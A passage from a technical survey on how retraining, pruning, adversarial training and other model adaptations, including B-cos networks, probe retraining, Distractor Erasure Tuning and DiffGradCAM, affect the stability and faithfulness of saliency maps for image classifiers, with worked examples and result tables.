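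The risk is greatest when the classifier is confident, because the loss and its gradient are then both close to zero. In the three-class example at the input (5, 1, 1), the probability of class 1 is above 0.999 and the gradient of its logarithm is about (0.0003, −0.0001, 0). Adding 0.0001·sin(100x₁) to the log-probability could change the first score by 0.01, about 30 times its original size. Srinivas and Fleuret note that random variation from training could have a similar effect.

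The gradient still correctly describes how the rippled model reacts to very small changes in x₁, but it misleads a user who cares about larger changes. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero suits that user better, since the ripple changes the score of x₁ by at most 0.01. SmoothGrad also helps. If its noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging over many noisy copies removes almost all of the ripple's contribution, although a random remainder of about 0.1 is typical with 50 copies.

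But neither method removes the 10x₃ term from the earlier example, because it changes the logit by a large amount over large distances. A user has to decide both which output to explain and how large an input change should count.

### Retraining the same network

Developers don't deliberately add ripples to a working classifier, but they do often retrain classifiers, and training involves chance. The network's parameters start at random values, and the training examples come in random order. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. As a result, one task can have many equally accurate models, a situation the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect.

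Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, measured how much this affects saliency maps. They trained each type of classifier several times, changing only the random seed, the order of the data or the dropout rate. For each pair of trained models, they fitted a linear classifier to guess which model had produced a given map. If M is the share of correct guesses, the separability of the two models is 2|M − 0.5|, and the consistency of a type of classifier is 1 minus the average separability. Consistency is 1 when the linear classifier can't tell the maps apart and 0 when its guesses are always right.

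The table shows some of their results. SHAP is a saliency method that estimates each feature's average contribution by including and leaving out different combinations of features. A support vector machine is an older type of classifier.

| Classifier | Data | Method | Mean accuracy | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | SHAP | 75.7% | 0.33 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | Integrated Gradients | 75.7% | 0.17 |
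| Three DenseNet-121s voting | Chest X-rays | SHAP | 80.8% | 0.34 |
| Small convolutional network | MNIST digits | SHAP | 99.0% | 0.07 |
| Small convolutional network | MNIST digits | Integrated Gradients | 99.0% | 0 |
| ResNet-18 | MNIST digits | SHAP | 99.4% | 0 |
| Support vector machine | MNIST digits | SHAP | 94.1% | 0.94 |

A consistency of 0.33 means that the linear classifier was correct about 83% of the time. Watson and colleagues found that the X-ray maps differed both in the lungs and heart and in the background.

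These scores show that the maps differ in some regular way, but not how large the difference is. Suppose two models have identical maps, except that one always gives a corner pixel a score of 0.001 and the other always gives it −0.001. A linear classifier could perfectly separate one model's maps from the other's, so the consistency would be 0, though no reader would notice the difference.

Watson and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the networks rather than the saliency methods. They also scored the maps for infidelity (how badly a map predicts the effect of changing the input) and for sensitivity to small changes in the input, and neither score was more than weakly correlated with consistency. This is weak evidence that the maps were right, because both scores have problems. The support vector machine's high consistency score doesn't show that the saliency methods are sound either.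 Its training has essentially one best solution, so retraining should produce almost the same model, and even a poor saliency method would give almost the same maps.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, used a measure that is easier to interpret, the share of highest-scoring features that two models' maps have in common when both models predict the same class for an input. If both maps were random, their top 10% of features would overlap by about 10%. They trained 100 networks for each condition, varying the initial parameters, the order of the data, the dropout pattern or all of these together. They compared only networks whose accuracy was within a set margin of the best, and used margins from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

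Apicella and colleagues used four saliency methods, including the gradient and occlusion. Their networks for photographs and clothing images were very similar in accuracy, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. Changing the initial parameters generally gave the lowest overlap between maps on three tabular datasets, while the source of randomness made less difference on the two image datasets. Having more near-equal networks didn't necessarily mean that their maps disagreed more. The researchers caution that low overlap isn't conclusive evidence that two networks work differently inside.

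Finding equally accurate models can take effort. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) describes 200 fine-tunings of CamemBERT, a French language model, on the same 8,000 texts. Only the random seed differed, but accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. The paper compares explanations from a subset of 100 statistically equivalent models. Without this selection, some of the variation between maps could come from differences in how well the models had learned the task.

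Maps are more stable when most of the network stays fixed. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) took six pre-trained image networks and trained only a small network on top of each to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated images. They repeated this ten times per network with different seeds and data splits. Among the networks that didn't mainly track image quality, the maps were typically stable across repetitions.

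But this test is much easier to pass than one that retrains the whole network. Grad-CAM combines grids of numbers from an inner layer, and those grids were the same in every repetition, so only their weights could change. Maps from different networks generally agreed only weakly, even when the networks' predictions were about equally good. For example, the predictions of DenseNet-161 and Barlow Twins had correlations of 0.63 and 0.62 with the human ratings. Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that such maps are weak evidence about which cues people use.

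According to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), even if a tree-based model and a linear model classify a person identically, the person may have to change different things to get another result from each model. If so, a faithful method has to give the two models different maps. Making the maps agree would give the person wrong advice about at least one of the models.

The variation may matter less for questions about a whole dataset. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares models through correlations between the scores of image regions. Most of these correlations were highly stable across seeds for ResNet-50 and Inception v3, even though individual maps varied. This kind of averaging over a dataset doesn't help a radiologist looking at one patient's scan.

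### Pruning and other training choices

Developers also prune models to make them smaller, removing parameters or whole units that seem to contribute little. *Evaluating Explanation Robustness to Model Pruning* reports that removing only the least important neurons badly altered the maps of most popular saliency methods without noticeably changing prediction performance.

Other results are less alarming. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) gives a single visual example in which a digit classifier's map remained very similar after 95% pruning. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) reports that light pruning made maps more concentrated. This effect peaked at about 10% pruning for the gradient and 20% for Integrated Gradients, and background noise began to return at 50% or more.

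*When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025) found that the effect of pruning also depends on the type of network. As pruning reduced accuracy, the interpretability scores of maps from convolutional networks usually stayed the same or improved, but most of these scores fell for vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. At 15% pruning, ResNet-18 improved in both accuracy and interpretability.

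*Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) suggests how some of the failures happen. In medical images, a pruning method called SNIP, which keeps the connections that most affect the training loss, generally preserved Grad-CAM maps centred on the lesion. Random pruning often produced diffuse or nearly blank maps. With 95% of the parameters removed, the gradients that Grad-CAM uses to weight its grids had collapsed. Such a map may misrepresent the pruned model even if the model still responds to the lesion. But heavy random pruning can also damage the classifier, so a bad map doesn't always mean that the saliency method has failed.

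Training a network to resist small deliberate changes to its input also alters its saliency maps. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) compared a ResNet-18 trained this way with one trained without it, using images of skin lesions. The network with this training had sharper maps that mostly highlighted areas inside the lesion, and the size of the changes used in training greatly affected the result. They compared the maps by eye, and some of the sharper maps still highlighted hairs or dark regions.

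Developers can also change maps on purpose. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) found that fine-tuning a model could radically alter the maps from several saliency methods, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell by only about 2% for its first guess and 1% for its top five guesses.

### Measuring how far the maps can move

Baniecki and colleagues turned this possibility into a measure of robustness. They started with the chest X-ray classifier whose Grad-CAM hit rate for atelectasis was 0.11. Fine-tuning raised the rate to 0.58 in one version and lowered it to 0.03 in another, with almost no change in AUC. The gap was larger for an enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the central part of the chest. The hit rate rose from 0.36 to 0.93 in one fine-tuned version and fell to 0.00 in the other, and both versions had an AUC of 0.87,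 slightly above the original's 0.83.

In an earlier benchmark, Saporta and colleagues found that saliency maps agreed poorly with radiologists' marks on chest X-rays, and they treated this as a weakness of the methods. The hit rates show that the model could be responsible instead. But the fine-tuned classifiers may not have made the same predictions as the original, because two classifiers can have the same AUC and be wrong about different patients.

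For the main experiment, Baniecki and colleagues paired each of three networks with each of four saliency methods, for 12 model–method pairs. The networks were DenseNet-201, which is convolutional, and two vision transformers, ViT and Swin-ViT. The methods were the gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and LRP. They left out Grad-CAM because it is specific to convolutional networks, so this comparison doesn't include the striking hit rates above.

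They fine-tuned each pair in two directions, once to make its maps agree with the radiologists' masks and once to make them disagree, and did so separately for each disease. A mask is the set of pixels that a radiologist marked as showing the disease. The fine-tuning used 668 X-rays, and the evaluation used another 234. For each evaluation image with the disease, they measured the agreement between map and mask for both fine-tuned models, and R is the average difference:

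R = average of [agreement of the aligned model − agreement of the misaligned model].

Baniecki and colleagues measured agreement between the map and the mask in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total score that falls inside the mask. Rank accuracy is the share of the highest-scoring pixels that fall inside the mask, counting as many pixels as the mask contains. If a mask has 1,000 pixels, and 300 of the aligned model's top 1,000 pixels fall inside it but only 100 of the misaligned model's do, the difference in rank accuracy is 0.2. They interpret a low R as robustness, since it means fine-tuning changed the maps very little.

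The next table gives R for rank accuracy. Every pair was run both with random initial parameters and with parameters pre-trained on RadImageNet, a collection of radiology images.

| Network | Initial parameters | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | LRP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet | Random | 0.058 | 0.012 | 0.037 | 0.005 |
| ViT | Random | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.064 | 0.010 |
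| Swin-ViT | Random | 0.028 | 0.183 | 0.243 | none |
| DenseNet | Pre-trained | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.046 | −0.003 |
| ViT | Pre-trained | 0.059 | 0.086 | 0.082 | 0.002 |
| Swin-ViT | Pre-trained | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.101 | −0.001 |

LRP has the lowest value wherever it has one, but this may reflect poor fine-tuning rather than greater robustness. Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning worked poorly for LRP, and it didn't converge at all for Swin-ViT with random initial parameters. Two of the other values are negative, meaning the models fine-tuned to agree with the masks agreed with them slightly less than the models fine-tuned to disagree. A successful search for the best- and worst-aligned models would be unlikely to produce that result.

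In the LRP experiments on ViT, fine-tuning also damaged the classifiers, without moving their maps much in the intended direction. Average AUC fell from 0.73 and 0.75 before fine-tuning to 0.60 and 0.61 in the aligned versions, and to about 0.50 and 0.49 in the misaligned versions, which is no better than guessing.

R is a lower bound on how far the maps could move, because the aligned model's maps can't match the masks better than the best possible model's would, and the misaligned model's maps can't match them worse than the worst possible model's would. A high R therefore proves that large movements are possible, but a low R may mean only that the search failed to find them. To treat LRP's low R values as evidence of robustness, one would first need a search that can move LRP maps when movement is possible.

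Even with a perfect search, R would be hard to interpret as a score for a saliency method. An edge detector, which doesn't use the model, would have an R of exactly zero and count as perfectly robust. A faithful method could have a high R because fine-tuning changed which part of the X-ray the classifier uses. Swin-ViT with SmoothGrad had the highest R, 0.243, although the model's average AUC was almost the same after fine-tuning in either direction (0.724 and 0.723). The change in the maps therefore can't be detected from AUC, and these results don't show whether SmoothGrad's maps correctly reflected a change in the classifier.

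R also depends heavily on the network, at least as much as on the choice of method. Baniecki and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the differences for individual images, with DenseNet and the gradient as the reference. For mass accuracy, switching to Swin-ViT raised the predicted difference by 0.058, while SmoothGrad raised it by 0.038 and LRP lowered it by 0.044. For rank accuracy, the corresponding changes were 0.072, 0.052 and −0.030.

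The effect of the saliency method also depends on the architecture. Integrated Gradients had a lower R than the gradient on DenseNet and a higher one on Swin-ViT, both with and without pre-training. Integrated Gradients would therefore look like the more robust of the two methods in a test on DenseNet alone, but the less robust in a test on Swin-ViT alone.

Baniecki and colleagues' conclusion that pre-training improves robustness is weaker still. Pre-training has a highly significant coefficient of −0.019 in the regression for rank accuracy, but for mass accuracy the coefficient is only −0.003, with a p-value of 0.15, so the data are compatible with no effect. The results in the table may explain why the evidence is mixed. Leaving out LRP, pre-training lowered R for rank accuracy in four pairs and raised it in five, and the largest reductions were in two Swin-ViT pairs.

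The small p-values in this experiment also make the results look more certain than they are, because for each network and each choice of initial parameters, all the fine-tuned models came from a single training run with one random seed. The regression used many images, which makes the estimates for those models more precise but doesn't show what would happen if the networks were trained again. Watson and colleagues found that a new seed alone can change a network's maps, so some of the differences between networks in the table may be differences between individual training runs. Repeating the experiment with several seeds would show how much of the variation comes from the seed.

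## Adapting the model so that its saliency maps are correct

Researchers can adapt a model by adding a term to the training loss, altering the training images, using a new architecture or just replacing the final layer. The resulting maps are usually steadier, sparser or closer to the object in the picture, but they aren't necessarily more faithful.

### Penalties on the maps

A developer can add a term to the training loss that penalizes bad saliency maps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a version by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez that penalizes large gradients at features people have marked as irrelevant. A 2019 version by Chen and colleagues doesn't need these marks, because it penalizes changes in the Integrated Gradients map when the input changes slightly. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, found that this penalty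 made maps more stable on several small datasets, including handwritten digits and flowers.

*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) checks whether such a penalty also makes maps more faithful. It uses Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency, which is based on the idea that flipping an image should also flip its map. For each training image, the procedure flips or crops the Grad-CAM map and compares the result with the map of the flipped or cropped image. The loss is low when these two maps resemble each other more than they resemble the maps of other images. Without the comparison with other images, a network could avoid the penalty by producing the same map for every image.

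Akter and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with and without the penalty to recognise three types of tumour in 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients. The penalty raised the hit rate from 27% to 36%, and the share of the map's total score inside the tumour from 11% to 18%. Accuracy went from 93.6% to 94.9%, but Akter and colleagues don't count this as an improvement, because accuracy varied by almost two points between splits of the data.

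Three tests of faithfulness gave different results. The network with the penalty did better when pixels were restored in the order of their scores (0.78 against 0.73), but the ordinary network did better when they were deleted in that order (0.36 against 0.41, where lower is better). Both networks scored 0.57 on a test that removes whole regions. The maps had therefore moved toward the tumours, but they did not clearly describe the classifier better.

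The maps may even have moved away from the evidence the model uses. Earlier research on the same scans showed that a classifier can identify the tumour type from information outside the tumour. Both networks recognised more than 94% of pituitary tumours, but their maps peaked inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. Those maps look bad to a radiologist, but they could correctly show what the networks used.

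### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is meant to improve adversarial robustness, and better-looking saliency maps are a side effect. For each training image, it searches for the small change that raises the loss most, usually with a limit ε on how much any pixel may change, and then trains the network on the changed image.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the sparser maps to an implicit penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the model's partial derivatives. If every feature can move by ε, the model's output can move by about ε times this sum, so training against such changes favours models for which the sum is small. Penalties on sums of absolute values tend to push many of the terms to zero.

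Suppose x₂ is always twice x₁ in the data. The models x₁ + 0.5x₂ and x₂ then make the same predictions. If each feature can change by up to 0.1, the first model's output can change by up to 0.15 and the second's by only 0.1, so adversarial training favours the second model. Its gradient map is (0, 1), which is sparser than the first model's map, (1, 0.5). Each map is correct for its own model. The second map is sparser because the second model doesn't use x₁, not because it describes the first model better.

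Adapting the model can greatly reduce its accuracy. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added blurring step inside the network. In the table, accuracy under attack is accuracy on images changed to cause errors. Sparsity is the Gini index of the gradient map, which is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the total score. Output instability measures how much the map changes relative to the change in the logits, so lower is better.

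| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Sparsity | Output instability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| Fashion MNIST | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| Fashion MNIST | Adversarial with blurring | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
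| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial with blurring | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial with blurring | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

On ImageNette, which consists of ten ImageNet classes, adversarial training lowered accuracy by more than 25 points and hardly made the maps sparser. It also increased output instability on all three datasets. Bhusal and colleagues take this to mean that the maps can fluctuate even when the logits barely move. But part of the increase may come from the measure itself, which divides the change in the map by the change in the logits. Adversarial training makes the logits less sensitive to small changes in the input, so the ratio can rise even if the maps are no less stable.

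Bhusal and colleagues did find that maps changed less under random noise after adversarial training. But Kamath and colleagues found that this advantage disappears on larger datasets. They compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, measuring what share of a map's highest-scoring pixels stayed among the highest-scoring after a small random change to the image. With adversarial training, the share fell from 38% to 17% for the gradient and from 26% to 19% for Integrated Gradients, but rose from 10% to 24% for LRP and from 29% to 56% for DeepLIFT. Adversarial training is therefore not a reliable way to stabilize maps in general, even setting aside whether the maps are correct.

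The maps of such a network are also hard to test. Margeloiu and colleagues compared their saliency maps of skin lesions by eye because the available numerical tests alter the input, which makes less sense for a network trained on altered inputs.

### Smoother activation functions

A gradient map can jump because the slope of a ReLU jumps, from 0 for negative inputs to 1 for positive ones. Bhusal and colleagues derive a limit on such changes for a model with one unit, f(x) = H(w · x), where H is the activation function:

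‖change in gradient map‖ ≤ max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖change in x‖.

H″ is the curvature of H, or how quickly its slope changes. ReLU's curvature has no finite maximum because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. A common smooth substitute is softplus, ln(1 + exp(βz))/β, whose curvature never exceeds β/4. With β = 10 and a weight vector of length 1, moving the input by 0.01 changes the gradient map by at most 0.025, whereas the same movement across ReLU's corner changes it by 1.

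Softplus with β = 10 differs from ReLU by at most about 0.07, but these differences can accumulate over many layers, so a developer may have to retrain the network. A smaller β makes the maps steadier but changes the original activation more. The formula covers only one unit, so smooth activations don't guarantee a small change in the map of a deep network.

Bhusal and colleagues pursue the same aim by blurring the grids of numbers in an early layer and adding the result back to the unblurred grids. This made the saliency maps of adversarially trained networks more stable relative to the logits, although these maps remained less stable than those of ordinary networks on all three datasets. In a study with 65 participants, people considered the maps from the blurred networks more sufficient and trustworthy. This shows that the maps are convincing, but not that they are faithful.

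Smoothing produces a different network, whose gradient gives more information about the effect of somewhat larger changes in the input. The original network's gradient was already correct as a derivative.

### B-cos networks

A more radical option is to build the network around its maps. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) replaces the usual weighted sum w · x in each unit with

|cos θ|^(B−1) · (w · x),

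where θ is the angle between the weights and the input. With B = 1 this is the ordinary sum. With B = 2, weights (1, 0) and the input (3, 4), the weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the unit outputs 1.8. The input (5, 0) points in the same direction as the weights and gives the full 5. Because poorly aligned weights produce weak outputs, training pushes the weights to resemble the patterns they detect. On CIFAR-10, a higher B gave noticeably better alignment.

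For any one input, the cosine is a fixed number, so the unit acts like a linear function, here with the weights (0.6, 0). *COMIX* (2025) explains that the layers of a whole network collapse in the same way into a single linear operation, f(x) = W(x)x. Each score in the saliency map is an entry of W(x) for the chosen class multiplied by the matching feature. The scores add up exactly to the output for that class, so many researchers regard B-cos maps as faithful by construction.

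*SIC* (2025) argues that these maps satisfy the axioms of Sundararajan and colleagues, including the rule that a feature must have a non-zero score if changing it alone changes the prediction. The argument treats W(x) as fixed, but W(x) changes with the input. In the example, the map at (3, 4) is (1.8, 0), although changing x₂ from 4 to 0 raises the output from 1.8 to 3. The map's scores add up exactly to the output, but they leave out x₂'s effect on the weights.

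The loss of accuracy is usually moderate. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) applied the idea to networks that classify graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. On two datasets the B-cos version scored less than ten points below the conventional network on F1, an accuracy measure that combines false alarms and misses, and on another it clearly beat the conventional network. The bigger drawback is that B-cos maps aren't available for an existing conventional network, so someone has to build and train a replacement.

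### Retraining only the final layer

Many developers freeze a large pre-trained network and train only a small classifier, called a probe, on top of it. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) found that the saliency maps depended more on the loss used to train the probe than on how the rest of the network had been trained, even though the probe holds less than 10% of the parameters.

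The usual loss is cross-entropy, which doesn't penalize the shared logit term described earlier. Gairola and colleagues showed how this term affects saliency maps by comparing two probes that make identical predictions. They arranged images of different classes in a grid and measured what share of the map's positive score fell on the image of the class being explained. With LRP maps, the share was 65.7% for one probe and 11.9% for the other.

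They therefore trained probes with binary cross-entropy, which gives each class its own yes-or-no probability. Adding the same term to every logit now changes the loss, so training constrains that term. On conventional ResNet-50 networks pre-trained with four methods that don't use ordinary class labels, the grid scores of LRP maps rose from 52% to 92% for DINO, 50% to 80% for MoCov2, 48% to 66% for BYOL and 19% to 51% for CLIP. Gradient times input and Grad-CAM didn't improve consistently on conventional networks. B-cos networks also benefited, and the score for DINO rose from 43% to 80%, so even maps that are supposedly correct by construction depended heavily on how one layer was trained.

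Accuracy barely changed. For three vision transformers, it went from 73.2% to 72.8%, from 77.2% to 77.6% and from 76.3% to 75.1%. On the DINO network, a more complex probe made of three B-cos layers raised accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1% and the grid score for Integrated Gradients from 70% to 89%. Three ordinary layers lowered the grid score.

Retraining the final layer takes by far the least compute of these adaptations, and almost no extra compute for anyone who has to train a probe anyway. But explaining a difference between logits would also remove the shared term, without any training. The grid test doesn't show how much of the gain from retraining this would achieve, since the new loss may also lead the probe to use different features.

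### Distractor Erasure Tuning

The adaptations above make maps better by some measure. Bhalla and colleagues claim more, namely that one kind of map can be correct only on a suitably adapted model. Their procedure, Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET), starts from a saliency method that keeps some pixels and erases the rest. A mask m contains a 1 for each pixel to keep and a 0 for each pixel to replace with a filler q, so the altered image is

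x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · q, pixel by pixel.

The filler comes from a distribution Q that doesn't depend on the image or its label. The saliency map is the mask with the fewest 1s for which the model's probabilities change by no more than a tolerance ε on average.

The sparsest mask depends on the filler. Take the model 3x₁ + 0.1x₂ at (1, 1), with a tolerance of 0.2 on its output. If the filler is zero, erasing x₂ changes the output by only 0.1, so the sparsest mask is (1, 0). If the filler is 10, erasing x₂ changes the output by 0.9, so the mask has to keep both features.

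Bhalla and colleagues fix the filler distribution Q and look for models that suit it, rather than searching for the right filler for each model. They call a model Q-robust if no other distribution would give it sparser masks on average. The term is meant to describe a model whose output doesn't change when irrelevant pixels are erased, which differs from adversarial robustness.

They define the ground truth in terms of the dataset. The signal is the smallest part of an image that contains as much information about the label as the whole image, provided that the rest, called the distractor, contains none. If camels usually stand on sand in the training photographs, the sand is part of the signal.

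The theorem is that the sparsest masks equal the signal if the model is Q-robust and Bayes-optimal and the signal is non-redundant. A Bayes-optimal model gives every class its true probability, and a signal is non-redundant if no smaller part of the image is enough to predict the label. A corollary is that masks from models that aren't Q-robust fail to recover the ground truth, which is the formal argument for adapting the model.

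Bhalla and colleagues first consider an ideal filler, which replaces the distractor with one from another real image. The result still looks like the data, so a Bayes-optimal model handles it correctly, and the sparsest mask that preserves the model's output is exactly the signal. Because the model is Q-robust, the actual filler gives masks at least as sparse as the ideal one does, and they conclude that the two sets of masks must be the same.

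That last step doesn't follow, because the actual filler could give masks that are too sparse. Consider images with two pixels, each 1 or −1, where the first pixel determines the class and the second is random. The correct mask is always (1, 0). A model that gives class A the probability (1 + x₁)/2 is perfect on these images. Suppose the filler is (1, 1), which is an image of class A. Erasing both pixels of any class A image leaves the output unchanged, so its sparsest mask is (0, 0), while the sparsest mask for a class B image is still (1, 0). If the classes are equally common, the masks keep half a pixel on average, and no other filler gives a lower average. The model is therefore Q-robust for this filler, but half of the masks are wrong.

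The same example contradicts the corollary. With grey, (0, 0), as the filler, every mask is (1, 0), which is correct. But the model isn't Q-robust for grey, since the filler (1, 1) gives sparser masks. Excluding fillers that resemble a particular class would remove this counterexample, but as stated, the corollary doesn't prove that adaptation is necessary. The practical worry behind it is still reasonable, because a real model may well perform badly on a half-grey photograph.

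### Fitting the masks and the model

DiET needs good masks to train the model and a suitable model to find good masks. Since it has neither at the start, it alternates between them:

1. Copy the original model and give every training image a mask that keeps all pixels.
2. Hold the new model fixed and adjust the masks to make them sparser while changing the model's output as little as possible.
3. Round the masks to 0s and 1s, with fewer 1s in each round.
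4. Hold the masks fixed and train the new model to give the same output for the masked and the full image, and to match the original model's output on the full image.
5. Return to step 2.

Bhalla and colleagues tested DiET on three ResNet-18 classifiers, each trained on a different dataset. In the first, Hard MNIST, a digit lies somewhere on a coloured background among smaller digits and patches of noise. The second contains chest X-rays, and they planted a barely visible patch of noise in every image labelled normal. When they moved the patches to the pneumonia images, the original classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, so it relied on the patch. The third, CelebA, contains photographs of faces labelled by hair colour, which they chose so that dark hair often went with glasses.

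They scored each map by comparing its highest-scoring pixels with the same number of ground-truth pixels. The score is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in either, so a perfect match scores 1. FullGrad, the best of the ordinary methods, combines the input gradient with contributions from the network's biases.

| Method | Hard MNIST | Chest X-rays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.821 |
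| B-cos network | 0.465 | Training failed |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.528 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.045 |
| Gradient | 0.117 | 0.017 |
| SHAP | 0.036 | 0.016 |

A score of 0.461 means that about 63% of the selected pixels belonged to the digit, compared with about 56% for FullGrad. The advantage on the X-rays was much larger. The adapted models made the same prediction as the originals on 99.6% of the Hard MNIST images, all of the X-rays and 99.5% of the faces.

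DiET still scored well on models that Bhalla and colleagues had trained to have misleading gradient maps. On Hard MNIST, it scored 0.454, almost the same as before, while the gradient's score fell to 0.002. On the X-rays, DiET's score fell to 0.631 and FullGrad's fell to 0.004.

The procedure needs access to the model's parameters and, normally, its training data. In one experiment, however, 1,500 unlabelled images worked nearly as well as the full training set. With 95% of each Hard MNIST image erased, the model adapted on those 1,500 images was 93.7% accurate, compared with 96.6% for the model adapted on the full set.

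### Whether the masks explain the original model

High agreement between the models' predictions doesn't show that the models use the same evidence. Suppose the original face classifier uses both the hair and the glasses to recognise dark hair, though either would be enough. The sparsest mask may keep only the glasses. DiET then trains the new model to give the same answer with the hair erased, so the new model doesn't need the hair. The predictions still match, but the mask leaves out the hair, which the original model also used. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) similarly warns that its own masks show features sufficient for a prediction, not everything that contributed to it.

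The theorem doesn't help here because its ground truth is a property of the task. A Bayes-optimal model uses all the information in the signal, so the evidence it relies on is nearly the same as the signal. A real classifier may ignore part of the signal or respond to irrelevant details memorized during training. Bhalla and colleagues hold that a saliency method must never mark a feature that carries no information about the label, but if the model responds to that feature, a faithful map has to show it.

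The X-ray result is stronger because the planted patch was both the task's signal and the evidence the original model used. However, DiET both fits masks and adapts the model, while the other methods in the table do neither, and the table has no row for masks fitted to the original model. Such masks might have done well on the X-rays. When Bhalla and colleagues erased everything except the true signal, the original model's probabilities changed by only 0.0032 in total, and the adapted model's by 0.0009. Unfamiliar inputs were therefore hardly a problem for the original model, and FullGrad's lower score probably had some other cause.

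DiET also did best on a test that erases the lowest-scoring pixels and measures the loss of accuracy. But the adapted models had an advantage, because DiET had trained them on images whose erased pixels were filled with a single random colour close to the dataset's average, and the test filled them with the average colour itself. Scores on the test therefore depended on how well the model tolerated erased pixels, as well as on the quality of the map. For example, the B-cos network matched DiET's overlap with the digits on Hard MNIST but did much worse on the erasure test, which Bhalla and colleagues attribute to its sensitivity to changes in the distractor.

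Testing DiET's masks on the original models is fairer, because those models were not trained to tolerate erasure. The masks still generally beat the gradient-based maps in this test. This suggests that the masks mark useful regions, though a map that only shows where the object is could also do well.

Some researchers think that training a model for the test is a requirement rather than an unfair advantage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls a map faithful only if its scores predict the effects of certain changes to the input and the model's training has covered changes of that kind. Otherwise, deleting a word may change the output only because the model wasn't trained on inputs with gaps. The training condition is sensible when the user wants to know how the model treats normal inputs. But it makes a faithful map impossible, by definition, for any model trained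 without such gaps. The effect of a deletion is still a fact about that model, and a map could predict it correctly.

The best reply to these objections is to deploy the adapted model in place of the original. Its masks then don't have to explain the original, and the two models' predictions agree closely, so the switch should do little harm. It may even help, since the adapted model was 96.1% accurate on Hard MNIST images with moderate random noise added, compared with 89.2% for the original. This reply largely succeeds for a developer who controls the model and cares only about future decisions, provided that the masks are faithful to the adapted model.

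There is some evidence that they are. On the face images, erasing the 40% of pixels that DiET ranked highest reduced the adapted model's accuracy to 56.9%. Its accuracy was 96.7% with the lowest 40% erased and 93.5% with a random 40% erased. The model wasn't specially trained to withstand the loss of the important pixels, so its tolerance of erasure can't explain the whole difference.

A good map on an adapted model is weak evidence of how the saliency method would perform on other models. If adaptation changed the evidence the model uses, the method may have been right both before and after. If the model kept using the same evidence and only the map improved, the method must have been wrong about the original model, so it isn't correct for every model.

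## Changing the method and leaving the model alone

A developer who doesn't want to adapt a model can change the saliency method instead. The method can explain the quantity that decides the prediction rather than a single logit, average over nearby inputs, or use only the model's outputs. These changes can make saliency maps harder to disturb, but they don't necessarily make the maps correct.

### Explaining differences between logits

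Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, change Grad-CAM so that a term shared by all the logits, which has no effect on the predictions, can't distort its maps. Grad-CAM uses the gradient of one class's logit, yᶜ. DiffGradCAM replaces that logit with

Δᶜ = yᶜ − mean of the other logits.

If every logit contains the same extra term s, the mean of the other logits contains it too, so

(yᶜ + s) − (mean of the other logits + s) = Δᶜ.

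The term cancels whatever function of the input it is, and the model doesn't need retraining.

Piland and colleagues also tried subtracting the largest of the other logits, or the logarithm of the mean of their exponentials (the log-sum-exp variant). The shared term cancels in both cases. Apart from a constant, the log-sum-exp variant explains log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the class, so it stays close to what the classifier's user sees.

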